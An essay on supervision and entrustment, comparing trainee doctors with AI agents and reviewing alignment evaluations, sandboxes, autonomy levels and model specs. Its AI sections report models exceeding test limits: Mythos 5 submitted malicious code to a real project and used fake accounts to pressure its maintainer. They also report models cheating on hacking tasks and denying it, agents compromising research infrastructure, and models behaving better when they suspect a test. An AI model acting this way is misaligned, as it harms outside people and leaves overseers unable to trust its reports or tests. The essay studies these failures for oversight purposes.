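States set their driving rules for whole age groups, but a hospital can judge each trainee separately, one task at a time. Many training programmes do this with entrustable professional activities. As ten Cate explains in *Curriculum development for the workplace using entrustable professional activities (EPAs)*, each one is a unit of professional work that a supervisor can hand over to a sufficiently competent learner. The supervisor also decides how closely someone will watch the learner.

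Lumbar puncture, in which a doctor passes a needle between the bones of the lower back to collect fluid, can illustrate the usual five levels:

| Level | Supervision | What the trainee does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The trainee only observes | Watches a senior doctor carry out the procedure |
| 2 | A supervisor is in the room | Carries it out while the senior doctor stands ready to take over |
| 3 | A supervisor is close by | Carries it out alone, and the senior doctor comes if called and checks afterwards |
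| 4 | No supervision | Decides whether the patient needs it, carries it out and deals with complications |
| 5 | The trainee supervises others | Stands beside a newer trainee at level 2 |

To reach level 2, the trainee might pass a test of knowledge and practise on a model. To reach level 3, the trainee should perform several successful procedures on different patients, with more than one senior doctor watching. For level 4, supervisors would also consider the opinions of nurses and other colleagues and how the trainee handled difficult cases.

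A trainee must know when to hold back as well as how to handle the needle, because a lumbar puncture can be dangerous for a patient with raised pressure in the skull. Someone with excellent technique who never checks for the warning signs has cleverness without judgement and should not reach level 4. A supervisor learns more about a trainee's judgement from one case in which the trainee rightly refused to go ahead than from another well-performed puncture.

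Harvard Medical School's *Questioning to assist in Supervision Levels and Entrustable Professional Activities (EPAs)* suggests quick questions for supervisors who have not seen a trainee do a task: how often the trainee has done it, how comfortable the trainee feels, and how the trainee would teach it to a peer. The question about comfort is the least reliable, because people with what Plato called double ignorance, who think they know what they don't, also feel comfortable. A trainee who has only confidence will find it harder to explain how to teach the task.

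Supervisors make such decisions informally every day. *Entrustment with health care tasks* (Jonker, 2024) recommends that a team make any lasting change to the level of supervision, based on proper assessments. Even then, the decision is a forecast. *EPA based assessment* describes how clinical teachers struggled to switch from reporting what they had seen to estimating how much supervision a student would need in future. Such a forecast can fail badly when the supervisor's presence affects what the supervisor sees, as it did with Gershon's teenagers.

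Level 3 partly addresses that problem. It lets a trainee act alone while someone can still help, and it gives the supervisor some evidence about unsupervised work before allowing more of it. A new driver usually goes from level 2 to close to level 4 in a day, since parents seldom ride with teenagers who have just got a licence. Bruce Simons-Morton, one of Gershon's co-authors, has suggested that adults withdraw more gradually during the first few months.

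There is little direct evidence that formal entrustment decisions make patients safer. Jonker writes only that they could, although *Formal Versus Informal Judgments* reports that Dutch programmes in obstetrics and gynaecology have used them for more than ten years.

### A trial of closer supervision

Finn, Metlay and colleagues (2018) tested whether trainees make fewer errors when a senior doctor watches more closely. *Effect of Increased Inpatient Attending Physician Supervision on Medical Errors, Patient Safety* reports their nine-month randomised trial on the general medical wards of a large teaching hospital. The trial involved 22 attending physicians, the senior doctors who are responsible for patients and teach the trainees.

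Each attending physician worked for two weeks under each of two arrangements, in random order. In one, the attending physician joined the trainees' morning rounds for patients who were already on the ward. In the other, the trainees did these rounds by themselves, and the attending physician was available, discussed the patients with them and examined the patients separately. The trial covered 1,259 patients:

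| Measure | Usual supervision | Closer supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors per 1,000 patient-days | 107.6 | 91.1 |
| Length of discussion of these patients | 202 minutes | 202 minutes |
| Time interns spent speaking | 64 minutes | 55 minutes |
| Interns who felt autonomous | 91% | 72% |
| More senior trainees who felt autonomous | 97% | 58% |
| Attending physicians who rated the quality of care highly | 80% | 100% |

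The difference in errors was not statistically significant. Physician's Weekly's *Effects of Increased Inpatient Attending Physician Supervision* also did not report any difference in deaths, transfers to intensive care or length of stay. Interns, who are in their first year after medical school, spoke 14% less when the attending physician was there, a significant difference.

The error rate in the trial was 15% lower with closer supervision, but the trial was too small to tell whether that was luck. If the reduction is real, a ward with 20 patients would avoid about one error every three days. The trial therefore does not show that closer supervision doesn't help, although people often cite it as evidence of that. The attending physicians plainly thought care was better when they were present, but they were rating their own work.

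The trial also compared close supervision with ordinary supervision, in which an attending physician already checked the trainees' patients. Those checks may catch most of the errors that any supervisor would. The trial took place in one hospital, whose programme, as Ciarkowski noted in a medical magazine, already emphasised autonomy. Trainees with less practice at working alone might benefit more from having a senior doctor on the round.

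*Association between independent practice time and patient outcomes in the emergency department*, a study of emergency departments in Taiwan, suggests that too little supervision can harm patients. Patients did no worse when trainees worked alone with them for between 30 minutes and two hours than when they did so for under 30 minutes. Beyond two hours, more patients came back to the department within three days. The times were not assigned at random, so crowding could explain this result by causing both long waits for a senior doctor and hasty discharges.

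### Protection now and practice for later

Close supervision can even hide errors from the supervisor. *Trainee Autonomy and Supervision in the Modern Clinical Learning Environment* reports that too much autonomy can leave trainees feeling abandoned, while too much oversight can keep them from raising concerns on rounds. An intern who notices a wrong dose but waits for the senior doctor to mention it is no longer acting as a second check.

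The greater worry is that people who seldom have to decide do not learn how. Suppose closer supervision prevents ten errors during a doctor's training, but the doctor, having had less practice at deciding, makes one extra error a year for the next 30 years. The supervision has then caused 20 more errors than it prevented. If the doctor instead makes one extra error every five years, the supervision has prevented four more errors than it caused.

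Finn and colleagues measured errors only during the trial, so they could not estimate any later harm from lost practice. Nine fewer minutes of speaking is weak evidence of such harm, since an intern may learn a good deal by listening. The possible rise in deaths among 18-year-old drivers would be more direct evidence if later studies had confirmed it and shown that lack of practice caused it.

Supervisors can reduce the conflict by letting learners make decisions that can still be corrected. An attending physician can ask the intern for a plan before offering one, and a parent can let a teenager misjudge a turn in an empty car park. Simons-Morton and Ehsani argue that mistakes are essential to learning because they provide feedback. This approach works only when the supervisor can step in before a mistake does serious harm, which is easier with a written prescription than with a car at high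 speed.

When a trainee doctor treats a patient, that patient bears the risk of the trainee's inexperience, but most of the benefit goes to patients the doctor will treat years later, often in another hospital. A hospital that counts only the errors on its own wards therefore has a reason to supervise trainees too closely. A shortage of senior staff can give a hospital a reason to supervise them too little.

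## Ability and judgement in AI systems

A hospital can take much of a new doctor's judgement for granted. The trainee has lived among people for more than twenty years, doesn't want to kill anyone and has faced problems they couldn't handle. Supervisors can therefore concentrate on skill and experience. The developers of an AI system cannot assume any of this, because training may make a system very good at a task without giving it the judgement a new doctor already has.

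### Whether intelligence brings good aims

*The Superintelligent Will* (2012), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives the best-known argument that an agent can have great ability without good aims. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent pursues for its own sake. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which is close to what Aristotle called cleverness. A machine could surpass every human in these skills and still have no final goal except to calculate more digits of pi.

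One argument for the thesis starts from David Hume's view that beliefs move people to act only when combined with a desire. If so, learning more facts need not change what a person wants. Bostrom thought the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong, as long as an agent could have one desire strong enough to override every other motive. And even if some moral facts move everyone who fully grasps them, a machine might plan superbly without being able to grasp them that way.

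Bostrom borrowed an example from another philosopher, Derek Parfit. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. Most people would call him irrational, but he could still be brilliant at getting what he wants, such as persuading his dentist to see him on Tuesdays.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. This is a claim about what is possible, so it does not show that any real system is likely to have bad aims. His argument for the danger depends on a second claim, that agents with very different final goals have the same reasons to gather resources, protect themselves and stop anyone from changing their goals.

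In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2022), Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that the argument for existential risk from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. A machine that could outwit humanity would need general intelligence, which in people includes the ability to reflect on goals and give some of them up. They find the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, plausible only for the narrower skill of finding means to an end. On their view, a machine able enough to be dangerous could also ask whether a goal such as calculating pi for ever is worth pursuing.

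That machine could ask the question, but it would need a standard for answering it. If its only standard is the goal itself, giving up the goal will look like a mistake. The objection is stronger for language models, the programs behind most current AI systems, because they learn a great deal about what people value from huge amounts of human writing. They can use this knowledge to interpret vague instructions. Understanding may therefore improve aims in practice, though nothing guarantees it.

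### Monitoring one's own thinking

In *Imagining and building wise machines*, first posted in 2024, Samuel Johnson, Igor Grossmann and colleagues argue that the main weakness of AI is instead a lack of wisdom. They describe human wisdom as a set of strategies for problems that analysis cannot solve. Some strategies, such as rules of thumb, deal with the problem directly. Others are metacognitive, meaning they monitor and steer a person's own thinking. These include intellectual humility, taking another person's perspective and adapting to context, and they help a person decide which rule of thumb to trust or whether to look for more information.

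Johnson and colleagues argue that AI systems are especially weak at metacognition. They expect improving it to make systems more reliable in unfamiliar situations, easier to understand, more cooperative and safer. Their proposal mainly addresses misjudged consequences and unrecognised ignorance. It does less about bad aims, because a swindler also becomes more effective by monitoring his own thinking well.

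*Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance* (Ji, Grossmann and Karimi, 2026) divides metacognition into monitoring, evaluation, control and adaptation. A system that looks up a drug dose might detect that two sources disagree (monitoring), treat the disagreement as a risk (evaluation), stop and ask a pharmacist (control), and check that kind of dose more carefully next time (adaptation). Ji and colleagues add that monitoring counts as metacognition only if its results are available to the later steps. By that standard, a system that reports its uncertainty and then carries on regardless is only monitoring.

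Monitoring also costs something, and Chuprov, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, express the trade-off as a sum to minimise:

Total cost = average of (loss from errors + cost of the method used) + cost of the controller

The controller is the part of the system that decides how carefully to handle each task. Suppose one task in ten will cause a loss of $20 unless somebody checks it, and a check costs $1. Never checking costs $2 per task on average, and always checking costs $1. A controller that picks out exactly the risky tasks brings the cost down to $0.10, so it is worth having if running it costs less than $0.90 per task. But if it misses half the risky tasks, the cost rises to $1.05 before counting the controller, and checking everything would be cheaper.

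Chuprov and colleagues acknowledge that the signals that trigger a check can be wrong. They also consider the objection that more computing power will make such management unnecessary, and reply that reasoning about uncertainty should make a system more robust at any scale.

### Designing experiments and choosing questions

Current systems have plenty of the ability that Bostrom called intelligence. Hall and Myers's *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (November 2026) describes AI as solving extremely complex open problems in mathematics "at a remarkable clip." ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, needed no more actions than people to complete levels of a test built from unfamiliar interactive puzzles. The test's designers had expected that people would continue to need fewer.

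Some of this ability also looks like judgement. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments. It used eight tasks, each a research problem in AI development. The model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI system, the same in every run, wrote the code. Sherburn compared 20 models with 24 human experts, using the best expert attempt at each task as the standard.

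The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, got as far as the experts with about 43% of the computing power they used, with a margin of error from 23% to 87%. Choosing a useful experiment requires some foresight about what each one could reveal, so this result counts against the idea that able systems must misjudge consequences. But the model was given the problem, and the results of each experiment soon showed whether it had been a good choice.

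Models do worse when they have to choose the problem. Hall and Myers compared AI research plans with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than he had, but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the scientific literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did far worse on concrete approaches. This comparison is a little unfair, since a model with a better idea than anyone in the field would score badly.

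### Judging research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell good research proposals from bad ones in AI safety, where experiments often cannot settle the question quickly. An AI system wrote 135 proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, a researcher who felt strongly confident had scored one proposal at least two points above the other, and the model must identify which one the researcher preferred.

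Scores from other researchers agreed with these preferences about 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, reached 60%. The other 18 did no better than chance once Baig and colleagues allowed for the small number of pairs.

Even the 60% could be partly luck. If 19 people each tossed a coin for every pair, the best of them would on average get almost 60% right. Baig and colleagues reduced the role of luck by averaging over several versions of each question. Fable 5 also improved from 48% to 60% when they let it reason for longer, which suggests it had some real ability to judge.

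The human standard is also shaky. Before the discussions, and without selecting for confidence, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time. Nobody has carried out the proposals to see which work, so the test measures agreement with experts, not whether the experts were right. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of the post announcing *TASTE* calculated that researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that neither the researchers nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion.

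The models' mistakes are more informative than their scores. Each proposal answered a question, such as how to anticipate attacks that existing tests miss, but judges were told not to dwell on how well it did so. When both proposals in a pair answered the same question, 42% of the models' explanations still relied on how well they answered it. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy by 17 percentage points, although there were only 18 such pairs.

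Intelligent people can usually set a consideration aside when told to. These models still gave too much weight to the question, even though the instructions had pointed out this bias. Their low scores are relevant to foresight, because judging a proposal requires predicting what the work will achieve. Their failure to correct for the bias is more relevant to unrecognised ignorance.

In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) judged a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, by using it and collecting other users' reactions. He describes it as having "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom." In his account, it solves extremely hard problems and is good at producing what an automated grader will score highly, but it struggles to work out what the user wanted. This is one person's impression, but his complaint about automated graders describes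 Goodhart's law.

Models have become better at one part of knowing their limits, which is avoiding hallucinations, or false statements presented as fact. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Within hours, the company had changed these figures to 2% and 9.4%, and it kept revising them. The exact rates are therefore doubtful, but both sets of figures show the more capable model hallucinating far less often.

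### An attack on a real software project

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that normally restrict hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the limits of the test and affected real people and organisations.

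In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the person in charge of the project to accept the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. In its written reasoning, the model had called the people it was targeting "personas," as if they were characters in the exercise.

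This could have been an honest mistake about the facts. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the episode from just before the attack, with a simulator supplying the responses so that nothing reached the internet. During a long task, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added statements to this summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the attack.

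With about four added statements, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the limits of the test. With 16 statements, it still attacked in every replay where the researchers let it continue. When they also added a section explicitly forbidding the attack, it attacked in only three of 25 replays, though with so few replays the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

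Other models behaved similarly. Six of the seven in this comparison, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on how the question is worded. When the models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, only three, all versions of Claude, showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

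In replays that ended in an attack, the models' written reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people or systems in 11% to 57% of transcripts, depending on the model. When Mythos 5 addressed possible harm, it often gave bad reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant. But a human programmer who used such an assistant would have the same instructions in the project.

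Järviniemi and colleagues sorted the model's clearly invalid arguments into 15 kinds, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. If the mistakes had been random, some would have supported the opposite conclusion. The researchers call this motivated reasoning. It resembles myside bias in people, except that the model was biased towards finishing its task.

The case fits the second reading of the saying, misjudged consequences, less well than it first seems, because a model that can state the harm when asked does not lack the information. It may have acted anyway because its aims put completing the task above everything else, or because it did not consider the harm unprompted, which would be a failure of metacognition. In Ji and colleagues' terms, the model could evaluate the situation when prompted, but the evaluation did not control what it did.

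Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, though they could not test this without details of how Anthropic trains its models. If they are right, an interview is a poor way to assess a model's judgement. Aristotle made a similar point about young people who use the proper language without conviction.

Another weakness of interviews is that models may not admit to cheating they have already done. In July, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported on an earlier study by the same institute, in which all five leading models cheated on hacking tasks and most would not admit it when asked. By contrast, the models in the replays gave accurate answers about an attack they had not yet made.

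### Better behaviour in newer models

In several tests, newer and abler models behave better than older ones, the opposite of what we would expect if ability made judgement worse. Claude Opus 5.5 was the only one of the seven models in the replays that did not attack at all. OpenAI also tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond their authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did.

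The newer models also recognise tests more often. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Opus 5.5 more often mentioned in its written reasoning that its alignment might be under evaluation, and that models generally did not attack when they reasoned this way. They think this may explain part of the improvement. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or awareness of the test.

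A simple calculation shows why it matters which explanation is right. Suppose that a model never attacks when it recognises a test:

| Model | Share of tests it recognises | Attack rate when it does not recognise the test | Measured attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 20% | 50% | 40% |
| Newer model with the same conduct | 80% | 50% | 10% |
| Newer model with better conduct | 20% | 12.5% | 10% |

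The two newer models look identical in the test, but in real work that neither classifies as a test, one attacks four times as often as the other. Examiners had the same problem with Gershon's teenagers, who drove safely with a parent in the car and much less safely without one.

The problem is growing for Anthropic's models. The company searches for internal signs that a model is treating a situation as a test and letting this shape what it does. According to figures collected in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), strong signs of this appeared in 32% of test transcripts for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether this awareness makes Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct the test results for the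 effect.

A model that suspects someone is checking its conduct has a reason to behave well, but one that concludes that nothing around it is real may decide that an attack does no harm. Mythos 5 apparently did so in July, although its surroundings were real. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions that the setting is simulated. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it recognised simulations too often for them to trust the results.

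Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI accepted a similar limit on its own evidence, adding that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings." The rate of zero is still better than 48% would have been. It shows that the model can stay within its limits, but not how often it does so when it does not suspect a test.

### Rare incidents and limited ability

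Serious incidents are rare across all the work these models do, but how rare depends on what one counts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The search found four, or one in 120 million, but in most of those transcripts the model had no opportunity to gain such access. An earlier search covered about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which the model might have had internet access, and found three cases, or one in 47,000. In AISI's test, where internet access was deliberately enabled, the model overstepped in about one run in five, though most of those cases were less serious.

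In all four of Anthropic's cases, the testers had told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had made this false. These cases are therefore weaker evidence of bad aims than the AISI replays, in which the model had information that the target was real.

A model that is unable to do serious harm will cause few incidents whatever its aims, so a low incident count does not show that its aims are good. Sima Guang preferred fools for a similar reason, since their limited ability limited the harm they could do. Relying on limited ability is useful while nobody can measure a model's aims well, because it does not require knowing them. But it works only while models remain unable to do great harm, and the companies that build them are working to make them more capable.

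## How AI systems are supervised at work

Companies already give AI agents work that could do harm, so they limit what the agents can access and have people check the results. They also write guidance for situations that no instruction covers, and train their models to follow it.

The idea of bringing up a machine instead of programming it in full goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing, who sketched it in an unpublished report in 1948. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) proposed building a "child machine" and educating it until it could think like an adult. Turing thought rewards and punishments could be only part of the teaching, and the machine would also have to learn to obey orders in some language. He expected its teacher to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside," though able to predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. Developers today are in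 much the same position, so they need limits that hold even when their predictions are wrong.

### What an agent may do without asking

The most basic limit is a sandbox, a closed-off part of a computer where an agent can work without affecting anything outside. OpenAI describes one in its documentation for GPT-5.2-Codex, an older coding agent. In the cloud, the agent works in an isolated container, with no network access unless the user turns it on. On the user's own machine, it can by default change files only in its current project, and it has to ask before running a command outside those limits.

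Developers also decide when an agent must stop and ask. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) retells a case from Anthropic in which Claude found the fault in a broken data pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair. Claude then asked an engineer whether to deploy the repair, pausing just before the step where a mistake could do much more harm. A wrong diagnosis would have wasted some computing time, while a bad repair in live use could have affected everyone who relied on the pipeline.

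A budget is a looser limit. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute*, reports that agents now control part of Google DeepMind's computing power. They choose and run experiments for the next Gemini model, and people can read their reasoning. DeepMind has not disclosed the size of their share. A budget caps how much computing power the agents can waste, but not the effect of a misleading result that ends up in the next model.

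Sandboxes can fail. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published that September, the company temporarily shut down the service that ran its training containers and restored it with tighter restrictions. For two weeks, it also paused one kind of training on its latest models intended for release.

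In August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and restricted it to higher-security research environments. Over the following week, the computing power going to Astra-class models in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by 59%. Researchers moved enough computing power to other models to offset about 85% of that drop, so the restriction limited one risky model without doing much to slow the work as a whole.

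Developers can also limit who uses a model. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. Anthropic cited a leap in the model's hacking ability. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws but was unsure how much better the model was at finding them.

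Restricted release reduces a model's reach, because fewer people can direct it, and gives defenders a head start, but it does not improve the model's judgement. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists the company's own trusted-access scheme, the Fairwind Program, among the safeguards for Gemini 4 Argon.

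### Levels of autonomy

Several researchers have tried to put such permissions on a scale. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by what is left for the user to do:

| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user makes the decisions, and the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | The user and the agent plan and work together, and either can take over |
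| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads but asks for the user's knowledge and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or about to do something risky |
| 5 | Observer | The agent works alone, and the user can watch it and switch it off |

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's autonomy as a design choice separate from its capability, so a very capable agent can work at level 2 and a simple one can run unattended at level 5. They also propose that an outside body test agents and certify the highest level at which each may operate in a given setting. An agent's permission to operate at that level would then depend on evidence, as it does for trainee doctors.

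In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face rank AI systems by how much control people hand over, from programs whose output has no effect on what happens next to agents that write and run new code by themselves. They argue that the risks to people grow with each step and that agents at the highest level should not be built.

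How people use AI systems matters as much as how designers intend them to be used. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that new users of Anthropic's coding agent let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

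Supervisors seem to move from approving each action to watching and stepping in, roughly from level 4 towards level 5. That could be sensible, because someone who clicks "approve" a hundred times a day soon stops reading what they approve. But the figures do not show whether watchers catch as many errors as approvers.

### Who checks the work

AI now writes most of the code at several large companies, and people are still closely involved. Google says AI generates 75% of its new code, which human developers then review, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Google's October report on Gemini 4 Argon found that AI was automating parts of the company's research while people remained involved. About 88% of code changes at DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

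That figure counts a change as steered whether the programmer typed one sentence of correction or rewrote half of it. People may also have reviewed some of the remaining 12% without contributing to them. The figure is better evidence that agents rarely finish a change entirely alone than that people catch their mistakes.

Anthropic measures how much of its AI research and development Claude leads, where leading means completing most of a task from a broad request under human supervision. The Rundown AI reports that this share was 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The index counts tasks by the human working time they represent. It relies partly on ratings by Claude, so Claude supplies some of the evidence about its own work.

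*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. On average, the scientists followed up on the output after only about a third of their requests, by asking for clarification, checking or revision. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request needed more expertise. This is a reasonable way to use limited attention if they can recognise which requests are hard. Some of them probably also checked answers outside the chat, which the study could not measure.

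People have less time to check each hour of work that AI agents do. OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October, according to The Rundown AI, up from 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human labour in August. If checking took a tenth as long as the agents' running time, it would fill more than half of a researcher's day. Running time is only a rough measure of how much there is to check, though, because an agent may spend hours on a short answer.

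### Deciding what to hand over

A manager who cannot check everything needs to know which tasks an agent can be left to finish. The best figures come from OpenAI's second report on the subject, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on 18 November. The company sorted the tasks that its researchers gave to agents by how long each would take a person, and estimated how many the agents completed without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results:

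| Time a person would need | Completed without help in March | Completed without help in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success depended even more on the type of task. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

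Suppose a task takes a person *T* hours, checking an agent's attempt takes *C* hours, and the agent succeeds with probability *p*. If the person does the task from scratch whenever the agent fails, then:

Expected hours with an agent = *C* + (1 − *p*) × *T*

Delegating saves time when the agent's chance of success is greater than the time needed to check its work divided by the time a person would need to do the task. For a three-hour task with a half-hour check, the agent needs to succeed only 17% of the time. At a 46% success rate, the expected time falls from 3 hours to about 2.1. At the 25% rate for serving code, it falls only to 2.75 hours. If the check takes an hour at that rate, the expected time rises to 3.25 hours, and the person would save time by writing the code alone. An unreliable agent can be worth using when its work is quick to check, as it is for a program that either runs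 correctly or crashes.

The formula assumes that the check catches every failure. If it misses a share *m* of them, and each missed failure costs the equivalent of *L* hours, the expected cost becomes:

*C* + (1 − *p*) × [(1 − *m*) × *T* + *m* × *L*]

The agent's success rate on the monitoring work is 79%. Suppose that a three-hour task again needs a half-hour check, that the check misses one failure in five, and that each missed failure ruins 100 hours of work. Delegation then takes about 5.2 hours on average, including ruined work, compared with the 3 hours a person would need. For an agent with a 46% success rate, where each missed failure ruins only 5 hours of work, the average is about 2.3 hours. The manager in this example should therefore delegate the work the agent is worse at. Human monitors miss problems too, so a fair comparison would add the hours lost to their mistakes to the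 3 hours.

The rise between March and October is less useful for this decision than it looks because, as OpenAI cautioned, its researchers may have changed what they delegate. Suppose agents succeed at 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If 26% of the delegated tasks are easy, the overall success rate is 23%. If researchers learn to pick tasks better and 72% are easy, the rate is 46%, although the agents have not improved. The real agents surely did improve, but these figures don't show by how much. A manager who delegates harder work because the average has doubled could be disappointed.

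It also matters who decides whether a task has succeeded. For its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge outcomes and left out uncertain cases, which would make the success rate too high if those cases fail more often. *Research Update* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, describes an agent built on the much older Claude 3.7 Sonnet that passed the automated tests on 38% of a set of real software tasks. But when METR's staff read a sample of the agent's code changes, they found none that a project could have accepted without further work. Agents have become far better since, but automated tests still check only what the people who wrote them thought to test.

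METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its two-hour tasks are ones that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours. Someone who knows the project might finish much sooner. A manager who uses a success rate for tasks of a given length should therefore check whose working time that length is based on.

OpenAI found in September that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention. A manager who counts only unaided successes would withhold work that an agent can do with an occasional correction. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue. The Rundown AI reports that researchers interviewed for the November study still criticised the agents' research judgement.

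### Written guidance on judgement

No manager can write an instruction for every situation an agent will meet. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have each published a document on how their models should behave, and they differ in how much they leave to the model's own judgement.

Anthropic allows its model the most judgement. In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude, it mostly explains values and the reasons for them, and asks the model to work out what they imply. Anthropic grants that rules are more predictable and harder to manipulate, but it prefers judgement because rules cannot anticipate everything and because a model trained to follow a narrow rule rigidly may learn the wrong lesson. For example, a model trained to always recommend professional help, even to people who would not benefit, might learn to put protecting itself above helping.

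There are still fixed limits. Anthropic forbids a short list of actions outright, such as helping to make biological weapons. For now, it also asks Claude to prioritize not undermining human oversight over its other values, including its ethical views, because training is imperfect and a model could have bad values without knowing it, which is Plato's double ignorance applied to aims. Anthropic expects the limits to loosen and has committed to giving Claude more autonomy as trust grows, but it regards handing AI systems power that people could not take back as a much more serious step.

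OpenAI also wants AI to use judgement, but ties that judgement more closely to the people giving the instructions. It revised its Model Spec in October 2026 because, according to its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models are taking more consequential actions and will meet situations their instructions do not address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work subject to both.

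*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage on the two ways a model can go wrong. A model that follows instructions only literally is of little use in cases its users did not foresee, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgement with its own. OpenAI wants the model to point out what the user may have overlooked, then let the user decide. If someone is about to send an angry email, the model can suggest waiting, but it should not treat its prediction that they will regret the email as a decision not to send it.

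Under the Spec, a model gains freedom when someone with the authority to do so grants it. A good record alone does not earn it more. Users can override some of the defaults, but neither users nor developers can override the highest-level rules, which require the model, among other things, to support oversight, correction and shutdown. However, OpenAI wrote in September that its own decision on whether to go further towards AI that improves itself must depend on its ability to preserve human control.

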